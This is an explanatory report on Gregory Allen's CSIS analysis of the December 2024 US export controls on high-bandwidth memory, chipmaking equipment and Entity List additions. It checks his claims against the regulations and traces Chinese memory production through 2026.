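# Gregory Allen's analysis of the December 2024 US chip export controls

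## What did the United States change in December 2024, and what is Allen's report?

On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on what companies may sell to China's chip industry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued two rules that day. One restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which nearly all advanced AI chips need, and more chipmaking machines. The other added 140 names to the Entity List. Companies need a licence to export to organisations on this list, and the US usually refuses it. The rules extended controls that began in October 2022 and that BIS had already revised in October 2023 and April 2024.

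Nine days later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by Gregory C. Allen. Allen explains the rules, describes what he sees as their gaps, and estimates how they will affect China's AI industry.

### Allen and his sources

Allen was then director of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS. He had joined the institute in April 2022, according to CSIS's announcement (2022), after serving as director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office. He has since left to found a research firm, Decision Tree Research. *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker profile for the 2026 industry conference SEMICON Taiwan, quotes *The Economist* on how close his earlier reports were to US policymaking. He is therefore a participant in this debate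 as well as an observer. He wants the controls to work, and his complaints are mostly that they came late or left something out.

Much of the report interprets the regulations, which run to more than 200 pages across the two packages, and readers can check that part against the text. Allen also relies on press reports and on conversations with unnamed government officials and people in the chip industry. Officials are a good source on what a rule was meant to do, but industry claims about how Chinese firms evade the rules are harder to weigh without knowing who made them. Allen does not say which departments his government sources work for. They told him that BIS listens to exporters more readily than other agencies do, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had all taken part in the argument over these rules, so the remark may come from one side of it.

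### Logic chips, memory chips and HBM

Logic chips perform calculations, and memory chips store data. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that the US company Nvidia sells for AI are logic chips. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, and NAND flash, which keeps its contents when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM. Its makers stack memory chips and connect them through holes in the silicon, and the stack sits beside the processor in a single package.

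This arrangement is meant to increase bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can pass to the processor in a given time. A processor that outruns its memory sits idle until more data arrives. Allen says data centre owners can't afford to have their AI chips waiting most of the time, since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them. He cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. In its main rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), BIS likewise explained that memory has to keep up as logic gets faster, or part of the processor's capability goes to waste.

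Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one US company, Micron, dominate the HBM market. Allen reports that Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, bought its HBM from these firms, mostly from Samsung. A US ban that covered only Micron would have achieved little, so BIS reached the two Korean makers through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools.

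### How a licence requirement becomes a ban

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and an exporter must check whether an item on it needs a licence for a given destination. A country-wide control requires a licence for every shipment of an item to a country, whoever the buyer is. An end-user control depends on the buyer's identity, and the Entity List is the main example. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, and it applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that use.

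Some machines can help make both old and new kinds of chips. Under an end-use control, the seller may ship such a machine without a licence to a Chinese plant that makes chips for washing machines, but needs a licence if it knows that the plant makes advanced processors. If the plant's owner is on the Entity List, the seller may need a licence in either case. Under a country-wide control, the seller needs a licence regardless of what the plant makes.

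Controls based on the buyer or the purpose of a purchase do less damage to ordinary trade, but they fail when the seller is deceived or does not look closely. According to Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the United States for years blocked sales of its best chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let commercial buyers in China purchase the same chips freely. Shell companies bought the chips and passed them on. The October 2022 controls dealt with this by covering all of China. Much of Allen's criticism of the December 2024 package concerns the places where BIS went back to relying on the buyer's identity or the purpose of the purchase.

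Each of these controls is formally a licence requirement rather than a prohibition. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications, and under a "presumption of denial" it expects to refuse them. Allen and Goldston describe such a policy as "de jure a license requirement but de facto a ban".

Allen writes that the new controls prohibit sales of advanced HBM to any customer in China, but the regulation is narrower. BIS presumes approval of a licence if neither the customer in China nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country on the same restricted list. It presumes denial for everyone else. A foreign-owned factory in China can therefore expect a licence.

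The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial. An administration that wants to allow a sale can therefore do so without taking the item off the list.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first package, which BIS summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), had two halves. One required licences for advanced computing chips, and for computers containing them, going to China. The other aimed at China's ability to make such chips itself. It required licences for items going to any plant in China that made chips beyond certain limits:

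- logic chips with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional designs of newer chips) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where a smaller number means a newer manufacturing process;
- DRAM with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely its features are packed, of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS decided case by case on those for plants owned by multinational companies. Americans also needed a licence to help with production at such plants, even if the goods were not controlled.

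The new limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions made for China. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. That made the new versions legal to sell there, but they were still very good for AI. BIS later described their capability for training models as "nearly comparable" to that of the originals.

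The revision of October 2023 closed this route. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS explained that it had dropped the speed of the link as a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old threshold for total performance or a new one for performance density, which BIS added to prevent further workarounds. The licence requirement also now covered sales to subsidiaries in third countries, so companies headquartered in China could no longer use them to buy restricted chips. BIS also controlled more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

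Both rounds concentrated on the processor, and neither placed a country-wide control on HBM sold as a separate component. End-use and end-user controls covered some HBM sales, but in Allen's judgement not enough to matter strategically. A Chinese company that could no longer buy an advanced Nvidia chip could design its own, have a Chinese factory make the logic part, and buy large quantities of memory from South Korea. BIS acknowledged in the 2024 rule that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM, and that neither the entry for AI chips nor the definition of advanced DRAM had previously covered it.

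### The December 2024 package

Allen sorts the two rules into eight actions:

1. A country-wide control on advanced HBM, with lighter conditions for older versions.
2. More chipmaking equipment under country-wide control, including tools for making HBM and DRAM and for advanced packaging.
3. More equipment under end-use and end-user control, chiefly tools that can make both older and newer chips.
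4. A large extension of the foreign direct product rules, so that US controls cover more equipment made abroad.
5. Exemptions for countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt controls matching those of the United States.
6. Eight new "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before it ships.
7. The 140 additions to the Entity List.
8. A licence exception for a "Restricted Fabrication Facility" (RFF), which lets a named, listed chip factory go on buying equipment for older kinds of chips.

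The list covers most of the package but omits software. BIS placed new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tools, according to its summary, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Some of that software allows less advanced machines to produce advanced chips. BIS also restricted design software where the supplier knows that a customer will use it for advanced chips to be made in China, and confirmed that a licence key for controlled software needs the same permission as the software.

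Allen reads the package as continuing a strategy with three aims, which he traces back to October 2022. The first is to deny China advanced AI chips. The second is to stop China from getting or making substitutes, which is why the controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. The third is to limit the cost to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced technology.

BIS named only two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. These match Allen's first two fairly well, although BIS refers throughout to military uses and human rights, while Allen says plainly that the HBM controls are meant to degrade China's AI industry. Allen's third aim is a sound inference from how the rules are built. BIS described the controls since 2022 as calibrated to affect advanced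 chip production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", and acknowledged that calibration makes rules more complex. The exception for older equipment and the lighter treatment of older HBM make more sense as concessions to sellers than as ways to hold China back.

The rules took effect on December 2, 2024. Exporters had to observe the red flags and the provision on software keys immediately, but BIS gave them until December 31 to comply with most of the rest, including the controls on HBM and equipment and the new foreign direct product rules. Companies could therefore keep shipping for four more weeks, after months of press reports that such controls were coming. Allen thinks such delays do serious harm because Chinese firms use them to stockpile. A temporary general licence, meant to give supply chains time to adjust, covers some HBM shipments until December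 31, 2026. It applies if the memory will go into products that are not themselves restricted, or into restricted products for permitted users outside the countries of concern.

Allen headed his conclusion "A Job Not Finished", partly because more rules were on the way. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said on December 7 that her staff would be working until midnight on January 19, the eve of the change of administration, and a regulatory notice two days later named a further package on the worldwide spread of AI technology. His larger complaint was that the Biden administration could revise its controls about once a year, while Chinese smugglers, shell companies, lawyers and officials could respond far faster. He counts the time spent on consultation as a policy decision, "and not always the right one", and would rather have simple controls that come quickly and change often than finely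 drafted ones that arrive too late.

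## Can China still buy or make high-bandwidth memory?

Chinese companies can legally buy only older kinds of HBM, and only under tight conditions. By late 2026 one Chinese company, CXMT, was making a newer kind in small quantities. Allen wanted to stop China from both buying and making HBM. In his CSIS report he wrote that cutting China off from HBM "would be a devastating blow to the country's AI ambitions".

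Allen cites idle processors and the high cost of HBM, and also points out that all advanced AI chips now share the same basic layout of processor and HBM. A company that wants to sell such a chip therefore needs a supply of HBM, however good its processor is. This argument depends more on the lack of a substitute for HBM than on its cost. Allen does not estimate how much performance a Chinese chip would lose with older memory, so his view of how much losing HBM would hurt China is a judgement.

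### What the rule controls

BIS's main rule defines the HBM it controls by memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, rather than by generation. A seller needs a licence to ship the memory to China if this figure is above 2 GB/s per mm². BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold.

A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid, because chip designers could have used more stacks, each smaller and below the limit, at little extra cost. Dividing bandwidth by area prevents this. The control also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if its bandwidth density is above 2.

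The licence requirement applies to all shipments to China, Macau and the other countries on the same restricted list. For shipments elsewhere, a seller needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the memory is for a company headquartered in one of those places. Allen is right that Huawei cannot legally buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam, but this part of the ban depends on the seller's knowledge, which is the weakness he criticises in other controls.

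Stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm² can go to China without a licence under License Exception HBM, if the sale meets these conditions:

- The seller has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and has no Chinese parent.
- The company that designed the finished chip buys the memory directly. It cannot use a distributor, and no other rule may bar it from receiving the memory.
- The seller ships straight to the site that will package the memory with a processor. That site cannot be a Chinese plant that makes advanced-node chips.
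- The finished chip stays below the limits for AI chips.

The main limit for AI chips is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips that score as low as 1,600 can also exceed the limits if their performance is high enough for their area.

BIS also wanted sellers to keep track of the memory. A packaging company from the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the seller, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything more to that designer or packaging site. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

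The country-wide control begins above 2, not at 3.3 as Allen says. The 3.3 figure is only the ceiling for the exception. Allen correctly gives the main conditions for selling less advanced HBM, which are that it be sold directly and not used in AI chips, but he describes them as an end-use and end-user control. Under an end-use control, a seller may ship unless it knows of a forbidden purpose. This rule requires a licence unless the seller can meet every condition, and BIS presumes denial if the buyer is Chinese-owned.

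The rule is therefore stricter on older memory than Allen's account suggests. He later writes that Huawei could fall back on "legally acquired HBM2". That is doubtful for its AI chips, because he explains earlier that buyers may not put this memory into products such as the Ascend line.

### Which generations of HBM China can buy

To work out which generations fall on each side of 3.3, Allen relied on The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article on a trade site that covers high-performance computing. It did not have the areas that BIS used, so it assumed that a stack covers between 100 and 125 mm². The fastest HBM2E delivers 461 GB/s, which gives:

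- 461 ÷ 100 = 4.6 GB/s per mm²
- 461 ÷ 125 = 3.7 GB/s per mm²

Both figures are above 3.3, so HBM2E does not qualify for the exception, and neither do the faster generations that followed it (HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4). The Next Platform put HBM2, by then eight years old, at about 3.1, which corresponds to roughly 310 GB/s over 100 mm². If the stack measured 125 mm², the figure would be about 2.5. At either size, HBM2 needs a licence by default but can qualify for the exception.

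The estimate that the fastest HBM2E is too dense for the exception is fairly reliable, because a stack would have to cover about 140 mm² to get down to 3.3 GB/s per mm². HBM2 has a smaller margin, and at 310 GB/s it would lose the exception if it covered less than about 94 mm². A slower HBM2E stack might also qualify if it ran below about 412 GB/s and covered 125 mm². Sellers have to do the calculation for each product, because the generation names are only a guide. Still, the estimate agrees with what officials told Allen, which is that they meant to leave HBM2 available to China with strict checks.

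### Memory already packaged with a processor

The control applies to HBM sold on its own. It does not cover a chip that combines HBM with a processor, as long as the chip's main function is processing. BIS was concerned about separate HBM because Chinese companies could add it to their own processors. It considered the existing limits on processing power sufficient for finished chips. Chinese companies can therefore still import HBM that they could not buy separately, as part of a foreign processor slow enough to meet those limits.

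Allen reaches the same conclusion when he explains why Nvidia could keep selling its H20 chip, which carried HBM3. However, the sentence he quotes in support is about a different product. It applies the controls to any HBM "permanently affixed to a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface". Such a circuit passes data in and out of the memory and does not do the processor's calculations, so attaching one to a stack does not exempt the stack from the controls. The preceding sentence in the rule does support Allen, because it excludes packaged chips whose "dominant function" is processing.

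### The gaps at CXMT and XMC

A ban on buying memory achieves little if China can buy the machines to make it. BIS restricted some equipment for stacking memory, but Allen thought it was too lenient with two companies.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading DRAM maker, and Allen considered it one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM. BIS did not put it on the Entity List. CXMT had reportedly begun buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, and it spoke openly of plans to mass-produce HBM2. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, but Allen thought this would hold back memory makers less than logic makers. Micron did not plan to use EUV until 2025 and was still competitive in most kinds of memory.

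Allen's main explanation for the omission is commercial. He quotes trade press reports that CXMT grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. It was aiming for 300,000, and for 11 percent of the world DRAM market, up from 1 percent in 2023. That growth required huge equipment purchases, which he writes the equipment industry found "too attractive to turn down". He also cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report that the Japanese government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. He suggests Japan may have said it would keep approving sales to the company whatever the United States did.

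The figures show why equipment makers would have fought a listing, but not that their opposition decided the matter. Allen cites no official who confirmed either explanation.

Allen also worried that CXMT's sales of older DRAM, supported by government subsidies, would give it experience and scale that it could later apply to HBM. CXMT would still need machines for stacking, but industry sources told Allen that Chinese suppliers were advancing faster in etching and deposition, which stacking depends on, than in lithography.

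The other company, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), is a subsidiary of YMTC, China's top maker of NAND flash. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. Industry sources told Allen that YMTC's network still obtained most of the US equipment it wanted through shell companies, and he calls XMC arguably the most important example. He also says XMC is reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM.

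In December 2024 BIS listed XMC too, citing a significant risk that it would become involved in advanced-node chips. But BIS also made XMC the only company eligible for the new Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF) exception. Allen conceded that this was stricter than before, when XMC was not on the list. He still saw it as a retreat from how BIS had treated YMTC, and he expected industry to ask for the same exception for every plant that BIS listed in future.

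### How strong are the safeguards?

Allen notes that end-use restrictions still apply to a plant with the RFF exception. He does not discuss the rule's new definition of advanced DRAM or the reports that sellers must file under the exception, though both are relevant to his argument.

The old definition relied on half-pitch alone, so factories could fit much more memory into the same area, by using more compact cells or by stacking chips, without reaching its limit. BIS replaced it with two tests, either of which is enough:

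- a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres;
- a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

Stacking raises the density because all the layers share one footprint. For example, a stack that holds 8 gigabytes (64 gigabits) on 100 mm² has a density of 0.64 gigabits per mm², more than twice the limit. A note to the definition creates confusion by requiring companies to measure capacity in gigabytes, which would give the same stack a density of only 0.08. BIS stated that the change was meant to capture HBM, so the limit makes sense only in gigabits.

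The new definition makes a factory that produces HBM an advanced-node factory, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. A supplier subject to US rules that knows what the factory makes needs a licence for almost anything it sells there. This gave BIS some control over sales to CXMT, but the restriction applies to each building separately. CXMT could make HBM in one building and ordinary DRAM in another, and keep buying equipment for the DRAM building. BIS treats a physical connection between two such buildings as a warning sign that the seller must resolve.

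For XMC, the RFF exception excludes the equipment that BIS considers essential for advanced chips. XMC may not use what it buys to make advanced-node chips, or to run or repair restricted machines that it already owns. The seller has several duties:

- It must notify BIS 45 days before it ships, with the buyer, the goods, the price and the expected date.
- It must report the installation of chipmaking equipment within 30 days.
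- It must confirm every February that the equipment is not making advanced-node chips, for at least five years after it last services it.
- If it learns that the use has changed, it has one business day to tell BIS.

Allen objects to all end-use controls because they fail when the buyer lies. He quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of buying machines for 28-nanometre chips and using them for 7-nanometre ones. He thinks XMC could do much the same by buying equipment for older chips and converting it to HBM later, and that BIS would then be acting too late.

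Allen overstates what XMC could get this way. He writes of it acquiring "advanced equipment", but the exception covers only older kinds. His objection about timing holds. BIS learns from the advance notice what is going to XMC, but not what XMC will do with it two years later. The yearly confirmation might reveal a conversion, but by then the machines would be in the factory, and the confirmation comes from the seller, not a government inspector.

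### Chinese production since 2024

Allen was right about CXMT's growth. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) puts the company's three main factories at about 100,000 wafers a month each, matching the total of 300,000 it was aiming for in 2024. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue reached 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier.

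Neither article mentions an Entity List designation for CXMT, and Reuters attributes CXMT's difficulty in catching up to limits on advanced equipment. This is weak evidence that CXMT was still unlisted in late 2026. Neither article mentions XMC.

HBM has come much more slowly than ordinary DRAM, and the reports on it seem to disagree:

- The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, the first report, had CXMT already making HBM3E in small quantities.
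- Reuters reported on October 28 that CXMT planned to start, and that one person expected limited production within two months.
- Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* used the industry's term for early runs made before a process is fully proven, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production.
- Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on November 25 that no Chinese company yet had HBM in volume.
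- EconoTimes wrote on December 7 that CXMT "is making limited HBM3E".

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as production. A company can make samples and small batches for months without reaching volume production, and none of these reports describes volume production at CXMT.

Two unnamed people told Reuters in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. In December, EconoTimes gave the same range as CXMT's current yield but cited no source, so its report should not count as a second confirmation or as evidence that yields have not changed. If the numbers are right, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones.

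One of the people told Reuters that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. One also expected CXMT's version to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory and were paying several times the normal price for memory from unofficial channels. Samsung was already selling HBM4 and had sent customers samples of its successor.

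Allen's warning about a "strong domestic Chinese HBM champion" had therefore come only partly true after two years. CXMT has the size and the customers, and it has moved on from HBM2 to a generation that the United States will not let it import, but it lacks the output. In 2024 Allen cited reports that CXMT might already be mass-producing HBM2, but according to Downing, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume two years later.

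It is hard to tell how much listing CXMT in December 2024 would have changed. By then the company had been buying HBM equipment for most of a year, and Reuters' sources say it was working on HBM3E as early as 2024. A listing would have made later expansion harder, including in the buildings where CXMT makes ordinary DRAM. CXMT's poor yields could come from missing equipment or from inexperience, and the reports do not show which.

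Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. XMC is an obvious candidate, given the partnership Allen described, but there is no public confirmation that it makes the memory.

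## How do the equipment rules and company listings reach tools made abroad?

CXMT and XMC need specialised machines to make HBM, and many of the leading suppliers are Japanese, Dutch or South Korean. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over almost any advanced chipmaking tool that contains a chip, wherever its maker is based, but it exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Japanese and Dutch governments therefore still mainly decide what China can buy from their countries.

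### Two classes of equipment

Allen's CSIS report divides the controlled machines into two classes. "Advanced node equipment" is useful only for advanced chips and falls under country-wide control. "Node-agnostic equipment" is useful for older chips too, so BIS relies on end-use and end-user controls for it.

Advanced-node equipment includes the etchers that cut the connecting holes in an HBM stack. BIS now controls etchers designed for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, if they cut faster than 7 microns a minute and vary by less than 2 percent. BIS believes older products do not need holes of this shape. It added the speed and evenness thresholds because a factory needs fast, even cutting to produce in volume.

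The node-agnostic class includes tools for multipatterning. Without EUV, Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. Multipatterning gets around this by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips this way, including AI chips for Huawei. Each exposure must line up with the earlier ones, so BIS added instruments that measure the alignment to better than 0.5 nanometres. BIS did not restrict these instruments country-wide because factories that make older chips have legitimate uses for them.

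Allen presents the changes as additions to both classes, but BIS also moved seven types of tool out of the country-wide class because factories commonly use them for older chips. They include less advanced DUV machines and some equipment for etching, heat treatment and cleaning. Removing those DUV machines is consistent with what officials told Allen, that the country-wide limit for lithography would start at the performance of the Twinscan NXT 2000i, a DUV machine made by the Dutch company ASML.

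The longer list of node-agnostic tools changes little for sellers already under US rules, because the 2022 end-use controls cover almost anything they knowingly send to an advanced Chinese plant. The list matters more for foreign sellers, because it determines which of their tools the new rules cover.

### The two new product rules

US controls already covered some foreign goods in two ways. They can cover a foreign missile with an American rocket engine because of its US content, usually if that content exceeds 25 percent of the missile's value. In 2020, the first Trump administration also used them to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the grounds that TSMC used US equipment. The new rules can also cover a machine because it contains a chip that another company made with US equipment. The law firm Covington called this a new approach for foreign direct product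 rules.

The rule for advanced-node equipment works as follows:

1. The tool must be on BIS's list of such equipment.
2. It must have a link to US technology. The tool may be a direct product of controlled US technology or software, it may come from a factory that uses equipment based on US technology, or it may contain a part from such a factory.
3. The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the tool is going to China, Macau or another country on the same restricted list.
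4. If all of this is true, the seller needs a licence unless an exclusion applies.

The other new rule covers sales that involve a Footnote 5 entity. It requires the same kind of link to US technology, but its list of products is much longer and includes node-agnostic tools and many parts. The rule applies when the seller knows that a Footnote 5 entity is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into equipment that such an entity makes or orders. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on where the product ships from and where the seller is headquartered.

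A toolmaker would struggle to find out how each chip in its machine was made. BIS reviewed supply-chain data and concluded that US tools are so common in chip factories that at least one was presumably used to make any given chip. If a tool on either list contains a chip, the seller must treat this as a warning sign that the rule applies, and must resolve that concern before shipping.

In principle a seller could rebut the presumption by showing that no US tool was involved. Allen thought this impossible in 2024, even for a Chinese machine with only Chinese chips inside. He called the change "a remarkable expansion" that could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment on Earth. He did not think Washington expected Chinese firms in China to comply. The rules put pressure on companies in the United States and allied countries, which have much more to lose if caught breaking them.

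Allen and Goldston later wrote that the package treats effectively all chips as being of US origin. That is close to the practical result, though the regulation has separate provisions for US-origin and foreign chips. If a listed tool contains a US-origin chip, BIS no longer applies any minimum share of US content. If the chip is foreign but was made with US equipment, the new product rules apply.

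### Three sales to China

Suppose three companies each want to sell an etcher for stacked memory to any Chinese buyer, and an alignment instrument for multipatterning to SMIC, a Footnote 5 entity. Each machine contains a chip, and no older US rule covers either machine.

| Seller and place of shipment | Etcher, any Chinese buyer | Alignment instrument, to SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| US company, from Malaysia | US licence needed | US licence needed |
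| South Korean company, from South Korea | US licence needed unless South Korea has equivalent controls | US licence needed unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Japanese company, from Japan | No US licence needed | No US licence needed |

The Malaysian case was a loophole that BIS wanted to close. According to Allen, US toolmakers had greatly expanded their manufacturing abroad over five years to keep supplying China without breaking the letter of the law. BIS already restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese factories, wherever the goods came from. *Slaying Self-Reliance* (2024), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, describes a concern that suppliers had avoided this restriction by putting people who were not "US persons" in charge of subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Under the new rules, the manager's nationality makes no difference,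 and a sale through a Malaysian distributor needs a licence too.

The South Korean company needs a US licence even though it makes the tool at home and may never have dealt with an American customer. Allen names SEMES as one such company. He adds that South Korean tools could replace certain US deposition tools, which lay down thin films on a wafer.

A Japanese company such as Tokyo Electron needs a US licence for both machines if it ships them from Malaysia. It also needs one if its Chinese subsidiary resells an alignment instrument to SMIC within China. If it exports directly from Japan, it needs only whatever permission Japan requires, because the US rules on multipatterning have no direct effect on those exports. This explains why officials told Allen that these controls would have the most impact once allies adopted them.

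### The exemptions for allies

BIS wrote two exclusions from the licence requirement for advanced-node equipment. One covers exports from 33 named countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union. The other covers exports from any country that has put the tool on its own control list and reviews licence applications under the same policy as the United States. Neither applies if the seller or its parent company is headquartered in China.

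Allen writes that Japanese and Dutch companies can export freely from home as long as their governments apply equivalent controls, and mentions the 33 exempt countries as a "partial caveat". But the regulation does not make the exemption for those 33 countries conditional on equivalent controls. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. It did not require them to have used that authority.

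The distinction matters because Japan might not meet the equivalence test. Allen and Goldston cite a July 2023 press report that Japan would not presume denial when it reviewed applications. Germany is also on the list, although Rhodium Group says it has resisted US export policy. Rhodium Group thinks BIS expected all the toolmaking countries on the list to adopt matching controls and could remove any that refused.

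Allen thinks allies have some reason to be grateful for the new rules. ASML threatened in early 2024 to leave the Netherlands, and he argues that US controls would now apply to it wherever it moved. The new rule would cover a move to Malaysia or Singapore but not one to France, which is among the 33 exempt countries, so it protects the Netherlands less than he suggests.

South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel are not on the list of exempt countries. Officials told Allen that the prospect of an exemption would encourage South Korea to join the existing arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, but he was not sure that it would. South Korea might prefer to leave the US rule in place, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against South Korea. Within a day of the US announcement, China had retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium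 and antimony to the United States. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston still described a South Korean exemption as a future possibility.

### What allied law allows

In their March 2025 report, Allen and Goldston compared allied export control laws and found that allies could do more than they had. Most allied systems grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, requires the consent of every member, including Russia, to add an item, which can take up to three years. It also rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

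Governments can still add items to their national lists without waiting for such an agreement. In 2023 the Netherlands did so for chipmaking equipment under an EU regulation that allows national controls for public security. Japan added 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law.

Allies have much less power over buyers and uses. The EU and its member states have no equivalent of the Entity List, and can restrict a particular company only through sanctions. Japan has a list of restricted users, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly placed such controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. None had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either.

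In 2019 Japan began to require licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, but it had no rule covering chemicals that Japanese firms made abroad. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea.

Allen and Goldston conclude that allies lagged behind the United States partly because they lacked legal powers, but that enforcement capacity and political will also mattered. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 support this, since both governments used powers they already had. But a government willing to control a tool for every destination may not be able to restrict it only for SMIC. Node-agnostic equipment needs such company-specific restrictions, because a ban on all sales would also hit makers of ordinary chips.

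### The 140 listings

BIS added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Allen writes that most of the additions are Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. The others include chip factories and investment companies. Rhodium Group found that the list now included nearly every prominent Chinese maker of front-end equipment, which forms the circuits on a wafer. Naura is the best known of the listed makers. The main exception was AMEC, which makes etching and deposition tools.

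Only 16 organisations are Footnote 5 entities, nine of them newly listed. Rhodium Group describes them as companies and research centres that work closely with Huawei, including several SMIC subsidiaries and XMC.

Allen asks why BIS needed to list these companies when, in theory, its end-use controls of 2022 and 2023 already covered most of what worried it about them. His industry sources say that SMIC, Huawei and others, like YMTC, had evaded those controls by using shell companies and partner firms to deceive US exporters. Listing a company removes any doubt about whether a sale to it needs a licence, but firms can set up new shell companies faster than BIS can list them.

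Allen also thinks the list will help allies. The Netherlands and Japan have fewer officials than the US to investigate Chinese buyers, and a list of names is easier to apply than a rule about what a factory makes. His later work with Goldston suggests this help is limited. Dutch and Japanese officials can consult the US list when a company applies to export a controlled tool, but they generally cannot require a licence for an uncontrolled tool based on who is buying it.

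His remaining reason is that allies had not matched US limits on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers, a gap he says the listings address. They do so only indirectly, because an ordinary listing covers goods that are subject to US rules, and many Japanese and European parts are not. Rhodium Group expected the loss of US suppliers to have little effect, because Chinese toolmakers had spent years reducing their dependence on them and building up stocks. It thought other foreign suppliers might still hold back sales in case their customer later became a Footnote 5 entity.

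Gaps in allied controls can also weaken US controls. According to Covington, BIS will review case by case, instead of presuming denial, some license applications to supply seven SMIC affiliates if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. So when an ally leaves a tool uncontrolled, a US company has a better argument for selling its own version.

### Warning signs and advisory opinions

BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on companies to check their own customers. The December 2024 rule gave them eight new warning signs. Two are a chip inside a foreign-made tool and a physical link between an older factory and an advanced one. The other six are:

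- A factory that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- The final owner or user is unclear, for example because a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier would normally install.
- The seller is unsure whether an item it has been asked to service or supply had the necessary licence.
- A customer wants service on a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work.
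- A new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company.
- A new customer asks for something designed for a company that is now on the Entity List.

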